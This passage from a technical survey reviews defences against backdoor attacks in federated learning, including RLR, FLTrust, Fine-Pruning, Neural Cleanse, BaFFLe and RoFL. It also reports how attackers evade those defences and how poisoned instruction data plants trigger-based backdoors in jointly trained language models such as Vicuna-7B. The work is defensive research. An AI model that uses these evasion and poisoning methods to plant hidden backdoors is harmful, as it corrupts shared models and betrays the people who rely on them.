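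An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can also make the sybils' updates look different from one another by adding noise that cancels out in the sum. FoolsGold's update histories, like FLDetector's, are of little use if clients rarely return.

### Robust Learning Rate: a vote on every parameter

Ozdayi and colleagues' own defence, Robust Learning Rate (RLR), holds a vote on each parameter. Every client votes for an increase or a decrease through the sign of its value. If the vote is too close, the server moves the parameter in the direction opposite to the average:

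$$\eta_k = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_i \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{i,k})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here η is the server's usual learning rate, $\eta_k$ is the rate for parameter $k$, and θ is a threshold that the server sets.

Suppose ten clients vote, two of them malicious, and the threshold θ is 4. For the first parameter, all eight honest clients vote to increase it and the two malicious ones vote to decrease it. The signs sum to 8 − 2 = 6, which passes the threshold, so the server applies the average. For the second parameter, the honest clients split four to four and both malicious ones vote for an increase. The signs sum to 6 − 4 = 2, which is below the threshold, so the server reverses the update. If the average is +0.03, it changes the parameter by −0.03.

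Reversing the step does more than ignoring the parameter would, because it moves the model away from the backdoor. In the Fashion-MNIST test, RLR reduced the backdoor's success from 100% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.9%. On IID CIFAR-10 data, the backdoor's success fell from 88.6% to 9.0%, close to the 6.6% of an unattacked model, and accuracy fell from 79.4% to 77.5%.

The threshold has to be higher than the number of malicious clients in the round, or they could win a vote on their own whenever the honest clients are evenly divided. The server therefore needs some idea of that number. The method also assumes that honest clients agree, and this assumption will probably fail first. If each of ten honest clients were equally likely to vote either way, the margin would fall below a threshold of 4 about 66% of the time, and the server would reverse those steps even with no attacker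 present. Ozdayi and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that every parameter's step is reversed less than 25% of the time.

Real clients with non-IID data agree on the direction of updates more often than they would by chance. In a test on handwritten digits divided by writer, RLR gave the best protection of the rules compared, with θ set to 7 and about 34 clients per round, around three of them malicious. However, RLR slowed training. The RLR paper suggests leaving RLR off until the model has nearly converged or the server suspects an attack, because RLR can also remove an existing backdoor.

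### FLTrust: comparing clients with the server's own update

All the rules so far judge clients by comparing them with each other. FLTrust compares them with an update $\Delta_0$ that the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own. It gives each client a weight and combines the updates as follows:

$$w_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

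The server weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to the server's own update, or by zero if the two point more than 90 degrees apart. It also rescales every client's update to the length of its own, so a client gains nothing by sending a longer one. Being in the majority does not let malicious clients change the direction of the server's update.

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0). An honest client with unusual data sends (3, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the server's update. A malicious client that trained mostly on ordinary data sends (8, 6), which has a similarity of 0.8. The server shortens both to length 1 but gives the malicious client more weight because its similarity is higher. A backdoor can therefore still get through if the attacker's update also serves the main task, and clients whose data differ from the server's lose influence.

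FLTrust requires the server to have clean data, which Dao and colleagues think is unrealistic. An operator might be able to collect a small dataset from people who agree to share it, but it would have to represent the clients' data fairly well, which is hard to check when the server can't see that data.

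## Can pruning and fine-tuning remove a backdoor from the combined model?

A backdoor that gets past the filters and the aggregation rule ends up in the global model, where the server can still try to remove it. The two oldest methods are pruning, which switches off some of the network's neurons, and fine-tuning, which trains the model a little further on clean data. Both come from ordinary machine learning, where one party holds the whole model and some trustworthy data to test it with, but a federated server usually has no such data.

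### Quiet neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, considered a customer who pays another company to train a model and gets back one with a backdoor. Their defence relies on activations, the numbers that neurons output for a given input. A large network has more neurons than its task needs, and many output zero or almost zero on clean inputs. Training on poisoned data can make these spare neurons respond to the trigger.

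The table gives invented average activations for four neurons.

| Neuron | Clean images | Images with the trigger | Effect of pruning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | none |
| B | 0.02 | 3.0 | weakens the backdoor |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | reduces clean accuracy |
| D | 1.2 | 4.0 | weakens the backdoor and reduces clean accuracy |

The defender doesn't know the trigger and so has only the clean column to go by. Fine-Pruning uses it as follows:

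1. The defender runs clean images through the model and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that detect visual features.
2. It removes the neuron with the lowest average and measures clean accuracy again.
3. It repeats this until accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, which was 4% in the tests.
4. It fine-tunes the remaining network on clean images.

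In the example, removing A changes nothing, removing B weakens the backdoor, and removing C reduces accuracy, so the defender stops. Liu and colleagues saw the same three phases in real networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The backdoor's success rate fell sharply after they had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. Pruning alone reduced the success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

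Fine-tuning alone can miss a neuron like B, which has almost no effect on clean examples. Training changes a neuron's weights according to how they affect the error on the training examples, so fine-tuning on clean examples leaves B's weights roughly as the attacker set them.

### Pruning with the clients' help

A federated server has no representative clean images to run through the model, but its clients do. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) have each client measure the activations on its own data and rank the neurons from least to most active. The server averages the rankings and prunes the least active neurons first. To decide when to stop, it uses a small validation set or asks the clients to report the pruned model's accuracy on their data.

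Clients send ranks instead of activations because activations could reveal something about their data, and because a malicious client could distort an average of activations by sending an enormous number. Ranks limit that client's influence. If nine honest clients put a backdoor neuron second in a list of 50 and a malicious client puts it last, the average rank is (9 × 2 + 50)/10 = 6.8, so the server will probably still prune it early.

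Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler majority vote. The server sets the share of neurons to prune, such as half, and each client marks every neuron "keep" or "prune". A malicious client can change each neuron's total by only one vote.

Non-IID data make this harder. In the main tests, each of ten clients held images of only three classes, so about three clients had images of any given class. A neuron that responded only to 9s would get about three votes to keep it. Three malicious clients could give a backdoor neuron the same three votes, and the server couldn't tell the two neurons apart. The tests had only one malicious client, so they don't show how well the vote works against several.

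Pruning alone usually failed in Wu and colleagues' tests of 18 backdoors, each of which made the model read one handwritten digit as another. Pruning by averaged rankings brought the backdoor's success rate below 10% in five cases, and pruning by majority vote did so in seven. Most of the other backdoors still worked almost every time. One that made the model read 9s as 5s still worked 99.9% of the time after the server had pruned 39 of the layer's 50 neurons.

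The defence therefore has a second step, which targets unusually large weights. If most neurons support the right label, a few backdoor neurons need such weights to overrule them. The server calculates the mean and standard deviation of the weights in the pruned layer and sets any that are too far from the mean to zero. For example, if the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the limit is three standard deviations, every weight outside ±0.15 becomes zero.

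In a very small network, with 8 neurons in one layer and 16 in the next, this step alone reduced the attack's average success rate from over 99% to 3.2%. It didn't work in a larger network, with 20 and 50 neurons in those layers, perhaps because the backdoor could use many neurons with ordinary weights. Pruning beforehand removes some of that spare capacity. Together, the two steps reduced the average success rate on Fashion-MNIST from 99.7% to 1.9%, but accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points.

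These results are mainly of historical interest because the networks were small, the images were simple, and most tests used a fixed pattern. Wu and colleagues report that the success rate of a distributed-pattern attack on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 70%, with less than 2% loss of accuracy. That is a large improvement, but it can still leave a usable backdoor.

### When one neuron does two jobs

Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to neurons that contribute to both the backdoor and the main task, like D in the table. D is the most active of the four neurons on clean images, so the server would prune it last. Removing it would weaken the backdoor but also worsen the model's performance on the main task.

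An attacker can make a backdoor hard to prune by training it into the neurons that the main task uses. Liu and colleagues tested an attack that did this and left the neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs as decoys. On the face recognition model, pruning reduced the backdoor's success rate only after accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%.

Fine-tuning is more useful than pruning against this attacker. The shared neurons are active on clean images, so training on those images changes their weights and can disrupt the backdoor. Fine-Pruning therefore combines pruning and fine-tuning. The table shows the backdoor's success rate (%) for the original attack and for the attacker who expects pruning.

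| Task and attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces, expects pruning | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech, original | 77 | 43.5 | 2 |
| Speech, expects pruning | 78 | 52 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, original | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, expects pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-Pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row and reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The traffic-sign figures are higher partly because that attacker had the easier goal of causing any wrong answer.

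Liu and colleagues don't claim that pruning and fine-tuning always remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from a model that the attacker helped to shape, and it may stop at a nearby model that is accurate on clean data and still has the backdoor. Adding noise to the model first would make this less likely. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, but only because fine-tuning would then amount to training from scratch.

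*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) chooses neurons by their sensitivity instead of their activity. The defender makes small changes to the neurons' weights, chosen to increase the error on clean images the most. A backdoored model then tends to predict the attacker's target class even without the trigger, because the changes act on the same neurons as the trigger. The method searches for a set of neurons that keeps the model accurate both with and without these changes, and prunes the rest. It can therefore prune a neuron like D, which a search for quiet neurons would miss, but this still removes whatever D contributed to the main task. The method also needs some clean data.

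Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary pruning works much less well in federated learning because the backdoor and the main task come to depend on the same parameters, which they call "poison-coupling". Their defence, *Lockdown*, tries to prevent this by having each client train only a subset of the model's parameters and revise the subset as training goes on. Afterwards the server keeps the parameters that enough clients (a "quorum") have in their subsets and removes the others.

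With ten clients and a quorum of five, for example, Lockdown would keep a parameter that seven clients train and set to zero one that only two malicious clients train. Lockdown requires honest clients to agree on which parameters matter, which is less likely when their data differ. Malicious clients can also try to put the backdoor in parameters that honest clients use. Because Lockdown changes how clients train, a server can't apply it to a model that already has a backdoor.

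### Fine-tuning a federated model

Fine-tuning doesn't require the server to decide which neurons are suspicious. A stronger version, super-fine-tuning, varies the learning rate on a schedule that begins with large steps, which should move the model far enough to lose the backdoor. It was designed for models trained in one place.

When Fenaux and colleagues applied super-fine-tuning to federated models, its large steps often made the gradients explode, which destroyed the models' weights. They suggest that super-fine-tuning may be very sensitive to its settings, or that federated training may produce models that respond differently to it. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

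Clipped super-fine-tuning clips the gradient to a maximum length $c$ at every step of the server's fine-tuning, just as norm bounding clips the clients' updates. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient of length 50 would normally move the model by 5, but with $c = 1$ it moves the model by only 0.1. The method removed a fixed-pattern backdoor that one client out of 20 had planted in a CIFAR-10 model.

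The server used 2,000 clean images in that test, which is 4% of the training set and slightly fewer than the average client's 2,400. Fenaux and colleagues also varied the number of images in a setup where 8 of the 20 clients were malicious and the server applied a filter or Krum before fine-tuning. Clean accuracy and protection both improved quickly as the number of images grew, but using more than 2,000 brought almost no further benefit. The best value of $c$ depended mainly on the number of images, so a server may not have to search for it again when something else in the system changes.

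The server also has to decide when to stop fine-tuning without knowing the attack success rate (ASR). Fenaux and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 passes over the data and kept the version with the highest clean accuracy. In every test, this version had an ASR below 50%. That supports the rule, but 50% is a generous limit because a backdoor that works almost half the time could be very harmful.

An attacker who expects fine-tuning can defeat it if the server uses no other defence. A single malicious client out of 20 can enlarge its updates so that the server cannot remove the backdoor without ruining the model. Clipped fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate only from 99.6% to 87.5%, and it reduced clean accuracy from 83.0% to 79.0%. Fenaux and colleagues therefore pair fine-tuning with a defence that acts on the updates.

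### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for the trigger itself. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class. As Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, describe this kind of search, a mask $M$ determines where the patch goes and a pattern $P$ determines what it looks like:

$$A(x) = (1-M)\,x + M\,P, \qquad \min_{M,P}\; \ell\big(f(A(x)), c\big) + \lambda\,\|M\|$$

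Here $x$ is a clean image and $A(x)$ is the same image with the patch. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model $f$ assigns the patched image to class $c$, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large masks.

Suppose the model has ten classes, and for most of them the search has to cover between 60 and 90 pixels to make the model classify any image as that class. If nine pixels are enough for "bird", that class is probably an attacker's target, because a backdoor lets a small trigger produce the target class.

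The defender can then add the reconstructed patch to clean images, keep their correct labels and fine-tune the model on them. This solves the problem with neuron B because the patch activates the backdoor neurons, so training can change their weights, which it couldn't do while they were inactive. The patch needn't be identical to the real trigger as long as it activates the same neurons.

Neural Cleanse needs the model and clean images, but not the individual updates. It assumes the trigger is a small patch that works on many different images, so it may miss a backdoor that responds to green cars, because no small patch turns a photograph of a dog into one of a green car. It could also flag a model that has no backdoor if a small patch happens to be enough to make the model assign images to one class. It has to search for a patch separately for each class, which takes much longer with a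 thousand classes than with ten.

In *FedBAP*, the clients carry out the search, so the server needs no images. Each client looks for the best mask on its own data. The server then averages the masks and rounds each pixel's value to 0 or 1. For example, if seven of ten clients give a pixel the value 1 and the other three give it 0, the average is 0.7, which rounds to 1. The clients then work out a pattern for the shared mask and use it in training to make the model depend less on that part of the image. FedBAP is therefore a client-side defence that uses a repair technique.

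These methods don't transfer easily to language models, such as one that many clients train together to follow instructions. Such a model writes text instead of choosing from a short list of classes, so Neural Cleanse would have no classes to compare. A trigger may also be a phrase, and Neural Cleanse's search can't adjust words smoothly as it does pixels. It is also uncertain whether Fine-Pruning works on language models, because Liu and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks and say they can't be sure it works on other kinds.

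### Removing one client's influence

If the server knows which client planted the backdoor, it can try to undo that client's part in training. Researchers call this federated unlearning. With FedAvg, the simplest way is to subtract everything client $k$ added:

$$G' = G^T - \sum_{t} p_k\,\Delta_k^t$$

$G^T$ is the final model, and the sum covers the rounds in which the client took part. Computing the sum requires a record of the client's updates. For the image model with 2.7 million parameters that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, one update takes up about 11 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Storing ten updates per round for 1,000 rounds would take about 108 gigabytes. A server that uses secure aggregation can't read individual updates, so it can't keep such a record.

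Subtracting the attacker's updates also doesn't give the model that training without the attacker would have produced, because the honest clients were responding to the attacker's changes. Suppose a parameter stands at 0.50 and a malicious update raises it to 0.60. Honest clients then bring it back down to 0.52 over the next rounds. If the server later identifies the attacker and subtracts 0.10, the parameter falls to 0.42, which is further from 0.50 than it was before the subtraction.

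The server therefore usually has to repair the damage that subtraction causes. One way is to train the new model to match the old model's outputs on clean inputs. This passes on ordinary skills but not the backdoor, because none of the inputs contains the trigger. Another is to restrict the changes to directions that matter little for the other clients' data. Neither method helps identify the malicious client, so the server needs a detector to find it before unlearning. If the detector wrongly flags an honest client, the server removes that client's contribution and leaves the backdoor in place.

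### Letting clients reject a round

BaFFLe rejects a suspect global model instead of repairing it. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The server sends the new global model to a random group of clients, along with several recent models that it has already accepted.
2. Each client measures the new model's errors on each class of its own data, and compares the change since the last model with the changes between earlier models.
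3. If the change looks unusual, the client votes to reject the new model.
4. If enough clients vote to reject it, the server discards it and returns to the previous one.

The number of votes needed to reject a model depends on how many clients might be malicious. If up to three of ten clients are malicious and three votes are enough, the attacker can reject every model and halt training. If eight votes are needed, the attacker's three clients can protect a backdoored model by accepting it, because only seven clients remain to reject it. The threshold should therefore be between four and seven, and enough honest clients have to notice the problem to reach it.

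Clients may not notice a backdoor. A client with photographs of green cars could find that the model now calls them birds, but if the trigger is a white patch that appears in nobody's data, the errors on ordinary images may hardly change. A multi-shot attack is similarly hard to notice, because each round changes the model only a little, and the clients compare it with earlier models that may already contain part of the backdoor.

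BaFFLe needs clients with labelled data who are willing to do extra work, and a set of mostly clean past models, but the server doesn't need its own clean data or access to individual clients' updates.

### Who holds the clean data, and what does repair cost?

Most of these methods need some clean data. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the server could use a trusted client's data, similar public data, or data from users who agree to share it. They point out that the set has to be small, because a server with plenty of representative data could train a model without federated learning.

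A small set may also be unrepresentative. If it has no pictures of trucks, neurons that recognise trucks look as inactive as backdoor neurons, and pruning may remove them. Measuring accuracy on the same set wouldn't reveal the loss. Clients with unusual data could be affected most, since their examples are the least likely to be included.

Too little data can also make repair ineffective. In *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), fine-pruning and fine-tuning with only 100 clean images left the backdoors in place. With the same 100 images, Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR to between 12% and 58% but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points.

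A server that can't measure the attack success rate will find it hard to decide how much accuracy to give up. Some of the backdoors that Wu and colleagues tested began to weaken only after clean accuracy had fallen. In those cases, a server that stopped pruning at the first loss of accuracy would have kept the backdoor, and one that continued would have damaged the model without knowing whether the backdoor was weakening.

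### Does the backdoor come back?

The clients can restore some of the lost accuracy by training the repaired model for a few more rounds. But any malicious clients still taking part can use these rounds to train the backdoor back in. Wu and colleagues saw the attack success rate rise during this step, which usually lasted about ten rounds, so they removed extreme weights again at the end.

The outcome differed between their two sets of tests. The table gives averages in per cent after the final removal of extreme weights.

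| Dataset | Success rate without extra training | Success rate with extra training | Loss of accuracy without extra training | Loss of accuracy with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 1.7 |

The extra rounds recovered most of the lost accuracy on both datasets, but on Fashion-MNIST they also made the backdoor more than three times as successful. Ten rounds is also few compared with a multi-shot attack, which can run for hundreds.

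A server can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on its own clean data after all federated training has finished. In many systems, training never finishes because people's language or photographs change and the model needs updating. The server then has to repeat the fine-tuning, and the model may lose a little accuracy each time. CRFL, which acts in every round, can reduce accuracy in a similar way.

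A defence can't realistically block every malicious update over a long period. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* describes "backdoor leakage", in which a defence's small errors accumulate until a continuously trained model has a backdoor. A filter that catches 95% of malicious updates and receives one every round still lets about 50 through in 1,000 rounds.

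The paper's solution, shadow learning, trains two models in parallel. The main model, or backbone, trains without any defence so that it performs well on the ordinary task. The second, the shadow model, uses a filter and stops training early, before many malicious updates get past the filter. This gives the server a model with less exposure to the attack, but requires training two models instead of one.

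## What is hidden from each stage, and does combining stages help?

A server can fine-tune the global model without seeing any client's update, but it must read individual updates to filter them. Lian and colleagues therefore sort defences by the signal each one uses and by whether the server or the clients read it. The table does the same for the main defences of each stage. Its last column shows whether a defence is practical when secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

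| Defence and stage | What it observes | What it needs | What it can miss | Practical with secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering filters (before) | Each update in a round | An honest majority in every round, with similar data | Malicious updates close to the honest ones | No |
| FLDetector (before) | Each client's past updates | Clients that return often | A client that attacks once | No |
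| Norm bounding (before) | The length of each update | A suitable limit | Short updates that keep pushing the same way | Yes, with proofs of length |
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum (during) | Each update | An honest majority with similar data; for the last two, the number of attackers | Small shifts within the honest spread | No |
| RFA (during) | Weighted sums | An honest majority, and clients that report their weights truthfully | Small shifts within the honest spread | Yes |
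| FoolsGold (during) | Each client's past updates | Honest clients with dissimilar data | A lone attacker | No |
| FLTrust (during) | Each update, compared with the server's own | Clean data like the clients' | Malicious updates that agree with the server's | No |
| CRFL (after) | The size of the global model | Noise that the model can tolerate | Attacks stronger than the certificate assumes | Yes |
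| Pruning and fine-tuning (after) | The model's behaviour on clean inputs | Clean data on the server or the clients | Strongly planted backdoors | Yes |
| BaFFLe (after) | The model's errors on clients' data | Labelled data and enough honest voters | Triggers absent from clients' data | Yes |

A client can also make its history less informative by behaving well on purpose. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an "on-off" attack, in which a client trains honestly until the server trusts it, attacks for a while, and then trains honestly again to recover its reputation.

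### Proving that a hidden update is short

Averaging needs only the sum of the updates, but clustering and medians have to compare updates with each other. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) explain in *RoFL* that such comparisons would require general-purpose computation on encrypted data, which needs too many resources to be practical at the scale of federated learning. Checking a norm limit is easier because each check involves only one client's update.

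RoFL has each client prove that its update respects the limit. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about some secret numbers is true without revealing the numbers. With a limit based on the median, a round could run roughly as follows:

1. The clients report the lengths of their updates, and the server sets the limit at 1.5 times the median. It needn't verify the reports, because the median tolerates false ones from up to half of the clients.
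2. Each client clips its update, masks it and sends a commitment to it. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the server can't read the contents, and the client can't change them later.
3. The client attaches a proof that the committed numbers respect the limit.
4. The server discards any update whose proof fails and flags the client that sent it.
5. The server adds up the remaining updates and removes the masks from the sum.

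The server also has to check the masks. The original protocol protects privacy but doesn't ensure a correct result, so a client with inconsistent masks could change the sum arbitrarily, even if its update was short. RoFL's commitments can be combined like the updates themselves:

$$\text{Com}(v_1, r_1)\cdot\text{Com}(v_2, r_2) = \text{Com}(v_1+v_2,\; r_1+r_2)$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two clients' values, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the random keys that hide them. This lets the server check the keys' total without learning any single key.

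In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, a norm limit stopped single-shot attacks, even by attackers who knew the limit. When one malicious client took part in every round, a backdoor for common inputs, such as green cars, stayed below 10% accuracy, but one for rare inputs reached 50% after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. Adding an artificial pattern to common inputs made them behave like rare ones, and backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85 points on digits and 25 on CIFAR-10. Norm limits may therefore offer little protection against a persistent attacker who uses a patch as the trigger.

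Lycklama and colleagues think such persistence is unlikely in large systems, because the attacker would have to control more than 1% of all clients, which could mean hundreds of thousands of devices. This argument is less reassuring for a group of 20 hospitals, where one client is already 5% of the total.

Later systems check updates in other ways, but a norm limit is still the usual test. *Armadillo* (2025) calls norm limits a pragmatic first line of defence and says that more sophisticated attacks can evade them. In *NOMAI* (2026), committees hold each client's gradient in secret-shared form and add it to the others only if it passes a chosen test. If that test is a norm limit, they accept a poisoned gradient of normal length.

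Clients can also prove that they carried out a training step correctly. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) mentions such proofs and notes that stronger guarantees require more computation on the client. A proof of this kind could rule out an update the attacker had edited by hand, but it wouldn't show that the client's photographs were labelled correctly.

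### Moving the work into trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer. The computer's operator can't read the data inside it, but outsiders can verify which program is running. A program running there could decrypt the updates, apply any filter or robust rule, and release only the combined result. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) measured the overhead of one such environment, Intel TDX, on three datasets and two models, and described it as acceptable.

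Google now uses this kind of hardware to train models for its Android keyboard, Gboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier system added noise and used either secure aggregation or a successor called Willow to protect phones' updates. In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and the protected hardware does the training. Before uploading, a phone checks a public log of the programs allowed to use its data. In Meta's Papaya system, phones do the training and protected hardware combines their updates.

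Google's change should make some attacks harder, although it is meant to improve privacy and Daly and colleagues report no backdoor defence. A phone that doesn't compute an update can't enlarge it or adjust it to evade a filter, but it can still supply poisoned data.

The new system also spreads out each phone's contributions. When an English model was trained for 5,000 rounds, no phone took part more than three times, and at least 1,822 rounds separated the same phone's appearances. Under the old system, the maximum was eight times and the minimum gap was 561 rounds. A multi-shot attack would therefore need many phones, but a filter that relies on past behaviour would have almost no history to use.

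An attacker could study a filter placed inside the hardware, because the public log reveals the program's code, though the operator can load some of the filter's settings without publishing them. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known security limitations. So far they have trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, far smaller than modern language models.

### Updates that look ordinary one at a time

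A server that can read every update may still miss an attack spread across several of them. Lian and colleagues describe attacks that shrink or rotate each malicious update while preserving their sum, so that filters do not flag any of them.

Suppose two malicious clients want to contribute a total of (2, 0). If both send (1, 0), their updates are identical, which could reveal the attack. If they send (1, 2) and (1, −2), the total is the same, but the cosine distance between the updates is 1.6, so the updates seem to conflict.

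This disguise makes the updates longer. Each now has length 2.24 instead of 1, and a norm limit of 1 would reduce their total to about (0.89, 0). In general, if $m$ malicious clients each respect a limit of $S$, then

$$\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i\right\| \le \sum_{i=1}^{m}\|\Delta_i\| \le mS$$

However they coordinate, they can't contribute a total longer than $mS$. A filter that compares only directions provides no such limit.

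The clients also have to take part in the same round. If the server samples only the first, nothing cancels the 2 in its second entry. If the server samples 10 of 100 clients each round, it picks any given pair together about once in 110 rounds. Malicious clients could instead wait to see which of them the server has chosen and then agree on their updates, but they would need a way to communicate during the round. Two of the coordinated attacks that Lian and colleagues reviewed were tested only with guaranteed participation, so they may work less well in practice.

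The disguise also relies on the server averaging the updates it accepts. A median doesn't add them up, so the parts may not cancel as planned. Secure aggregation makes the disguise unnecessary, because the server sees only the total. Checks on the total or on the model's behaviour should be harder to evade with such a disguise, but according to Lian and colleagues they are largely untested against these attacks.

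Splitting the trigger among clients didn't help attackers evade filters in Lian and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust accepted 58% of malicious updates when each of four clients trained on a quarter of the trigger, compared with 64% when they all used the whole trigger.

### How many attackers are in a round?

Several defences need to know how many malicious clients to expect, but random sampling makes this number vary. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10, the probability that it chooses no malicious clients is

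$$\frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.33$$

The table shows what would happen with a filter that ranks updates perfectly and always discards the two most suspicious.

| Malicious clients in the round | Share of rounds | Honest updates discarded | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 41% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 1% | 0 | 2 or more |

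Over 300 rounds, this filter would discard about 320 honest updates and accept about 21 malicious ones. More than half of the updates it discards are honest, although it never ranks an honest update as more suspicious than a malicious one. If it discarded only one update per round, it would discard about 99 honest updates but accept about 99 malicious ones.

Real filters also make ranking mistakes, so they will do worse. The problem affects Multi-Krum, which removes a fixed number of updates, and FAROS, which keeps a fixed number. A filter with a flexible threshold can accept every update in a round without attackers, but it needs a reliable way to tell an unusual honest client from a malicious one.

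### Poisoned data on honest clients

Honest clients can introduce a backdoor without knowing it. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies clients that jointly train a language model to follow instructions. Such clients may use text from public or crowdsourced collections, where an attacker can plant poisoned examples. Training on those examples teaches the model the backdoor, even though the clients follow the training procedure honestly.

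In the main tests, ten clients with IID data trained two language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, to answer questions. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a few meaningless letter pairs. With 10% of the training data poisoned and spread over the clients, the ASR was between 93% and 99.5%, and with only 2% poisoned it was still above 70%.

Zhao and colleagues describe an affected client's update as a mixture:

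$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{backdoor}} + \varepsilon_k$$

The first part serves the ordinary task, the second serves the backdoor, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. λ sets the backdoor's share. The backdoor parts point in similar directions, so averaging doesn't cancel them. If all ten clients change a parameter by +0.02, the average change is +0.02, and no client stands out from the others. That average is twice what results when one client changes the parameter by +0.10 and the other nine leave it unchanged.

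They then varied the share of clients with poisoned data. Krum and FreqFed kept the ASR close to zero while fewer than half of the clients were poisoned, and reduced ordinary accuracy by 1% to 2% on average. Both became ineffective once poisoned clients were the majority. A third defence, FoundationFL, adds artificial updates and then applies a robust rule such as the median. The ASR against it rose gradually even when most clients were clean.

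The paper's abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which overstates the results for Krum and FreqFed. Still, a widely used poisoned dataset could reach most clients without the attacker controlling any of them. As more clients were affected, the attacker needed a smaller share of poisoned examples to reach an ASR of 60%.

Timing also matters, because a server that starts filtering late may find nothing unusual in the updates. The backdoor part of the combined update grew quickly, peaked and then faded, since a model that has learned the backdoor has little left to learn from the poisoned examples. Affected clients' updates then look much like clean ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest better data cleaning on clients, but they didn't test whether the server could repair the model afterwards.

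### The case for combining two kinds of defence

Fenaux and colleagues argue that a server should combine a defence against large deviations with one against small deviations. Suppose a filter stops every attack with a deviation above $\delta_1$, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with a deviation below $\delta_2$. An attack can then succeed only if its deviation δ satisfies

$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

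If a filter catches attacks with a deviation above 3 and fine-tuning removes those with a deviation up to 2, an attack with a deviation of 2.5 gets past both. If fine-tuning worked up to 3.2, no deviation would get an attack past both. Two filters with thresholds of 3 and 4 don't achieve this, because any attack with a deviation below 3 gets past both.

This is why Fenaux and colleagues criticise some existing combinations. Krum doesn't make up for FoolsGold's weakness against a lone attacker, because one malicious client can also defeat Krum. Pruning and fine-tuning both repair the model, so a strongly planted backdoor may survive both. FLAME combines several steps, but multiple clients with small deviations can still defeat it.

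Fenaux and colleagues tested their own combinations of defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The attacker knew the defence, its settings and all the honest updates before choosing the malicious ones. A defence counted as broken if the attack success rate (ASR) reached 50%. With eight malicious clients, the ASR was above 98% against each defence in the table when used alone.

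The fine-tuning step was clipped super-fine-tuning. Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of updates with the best scores on three distance measures. Median of means averages random groups of updates and takes the median of the averages. The last two columns are for eight malicious clients, or for the smallest number that broke the combination.

| Defence on the updates | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | Needed when combined with fine-tuning | ASR of the combination (%) | Clean accuracy of the combination (%) |
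|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |

Three combinations withstood the attack, and they also did so on MNIST and on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. This is a large improvement against a very well-informed attacker. But the combination with Multi-Metrics succeeded only partly, because the backdoor still worked on more than a third of triggered images.

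### Does the argument guarantee protection?

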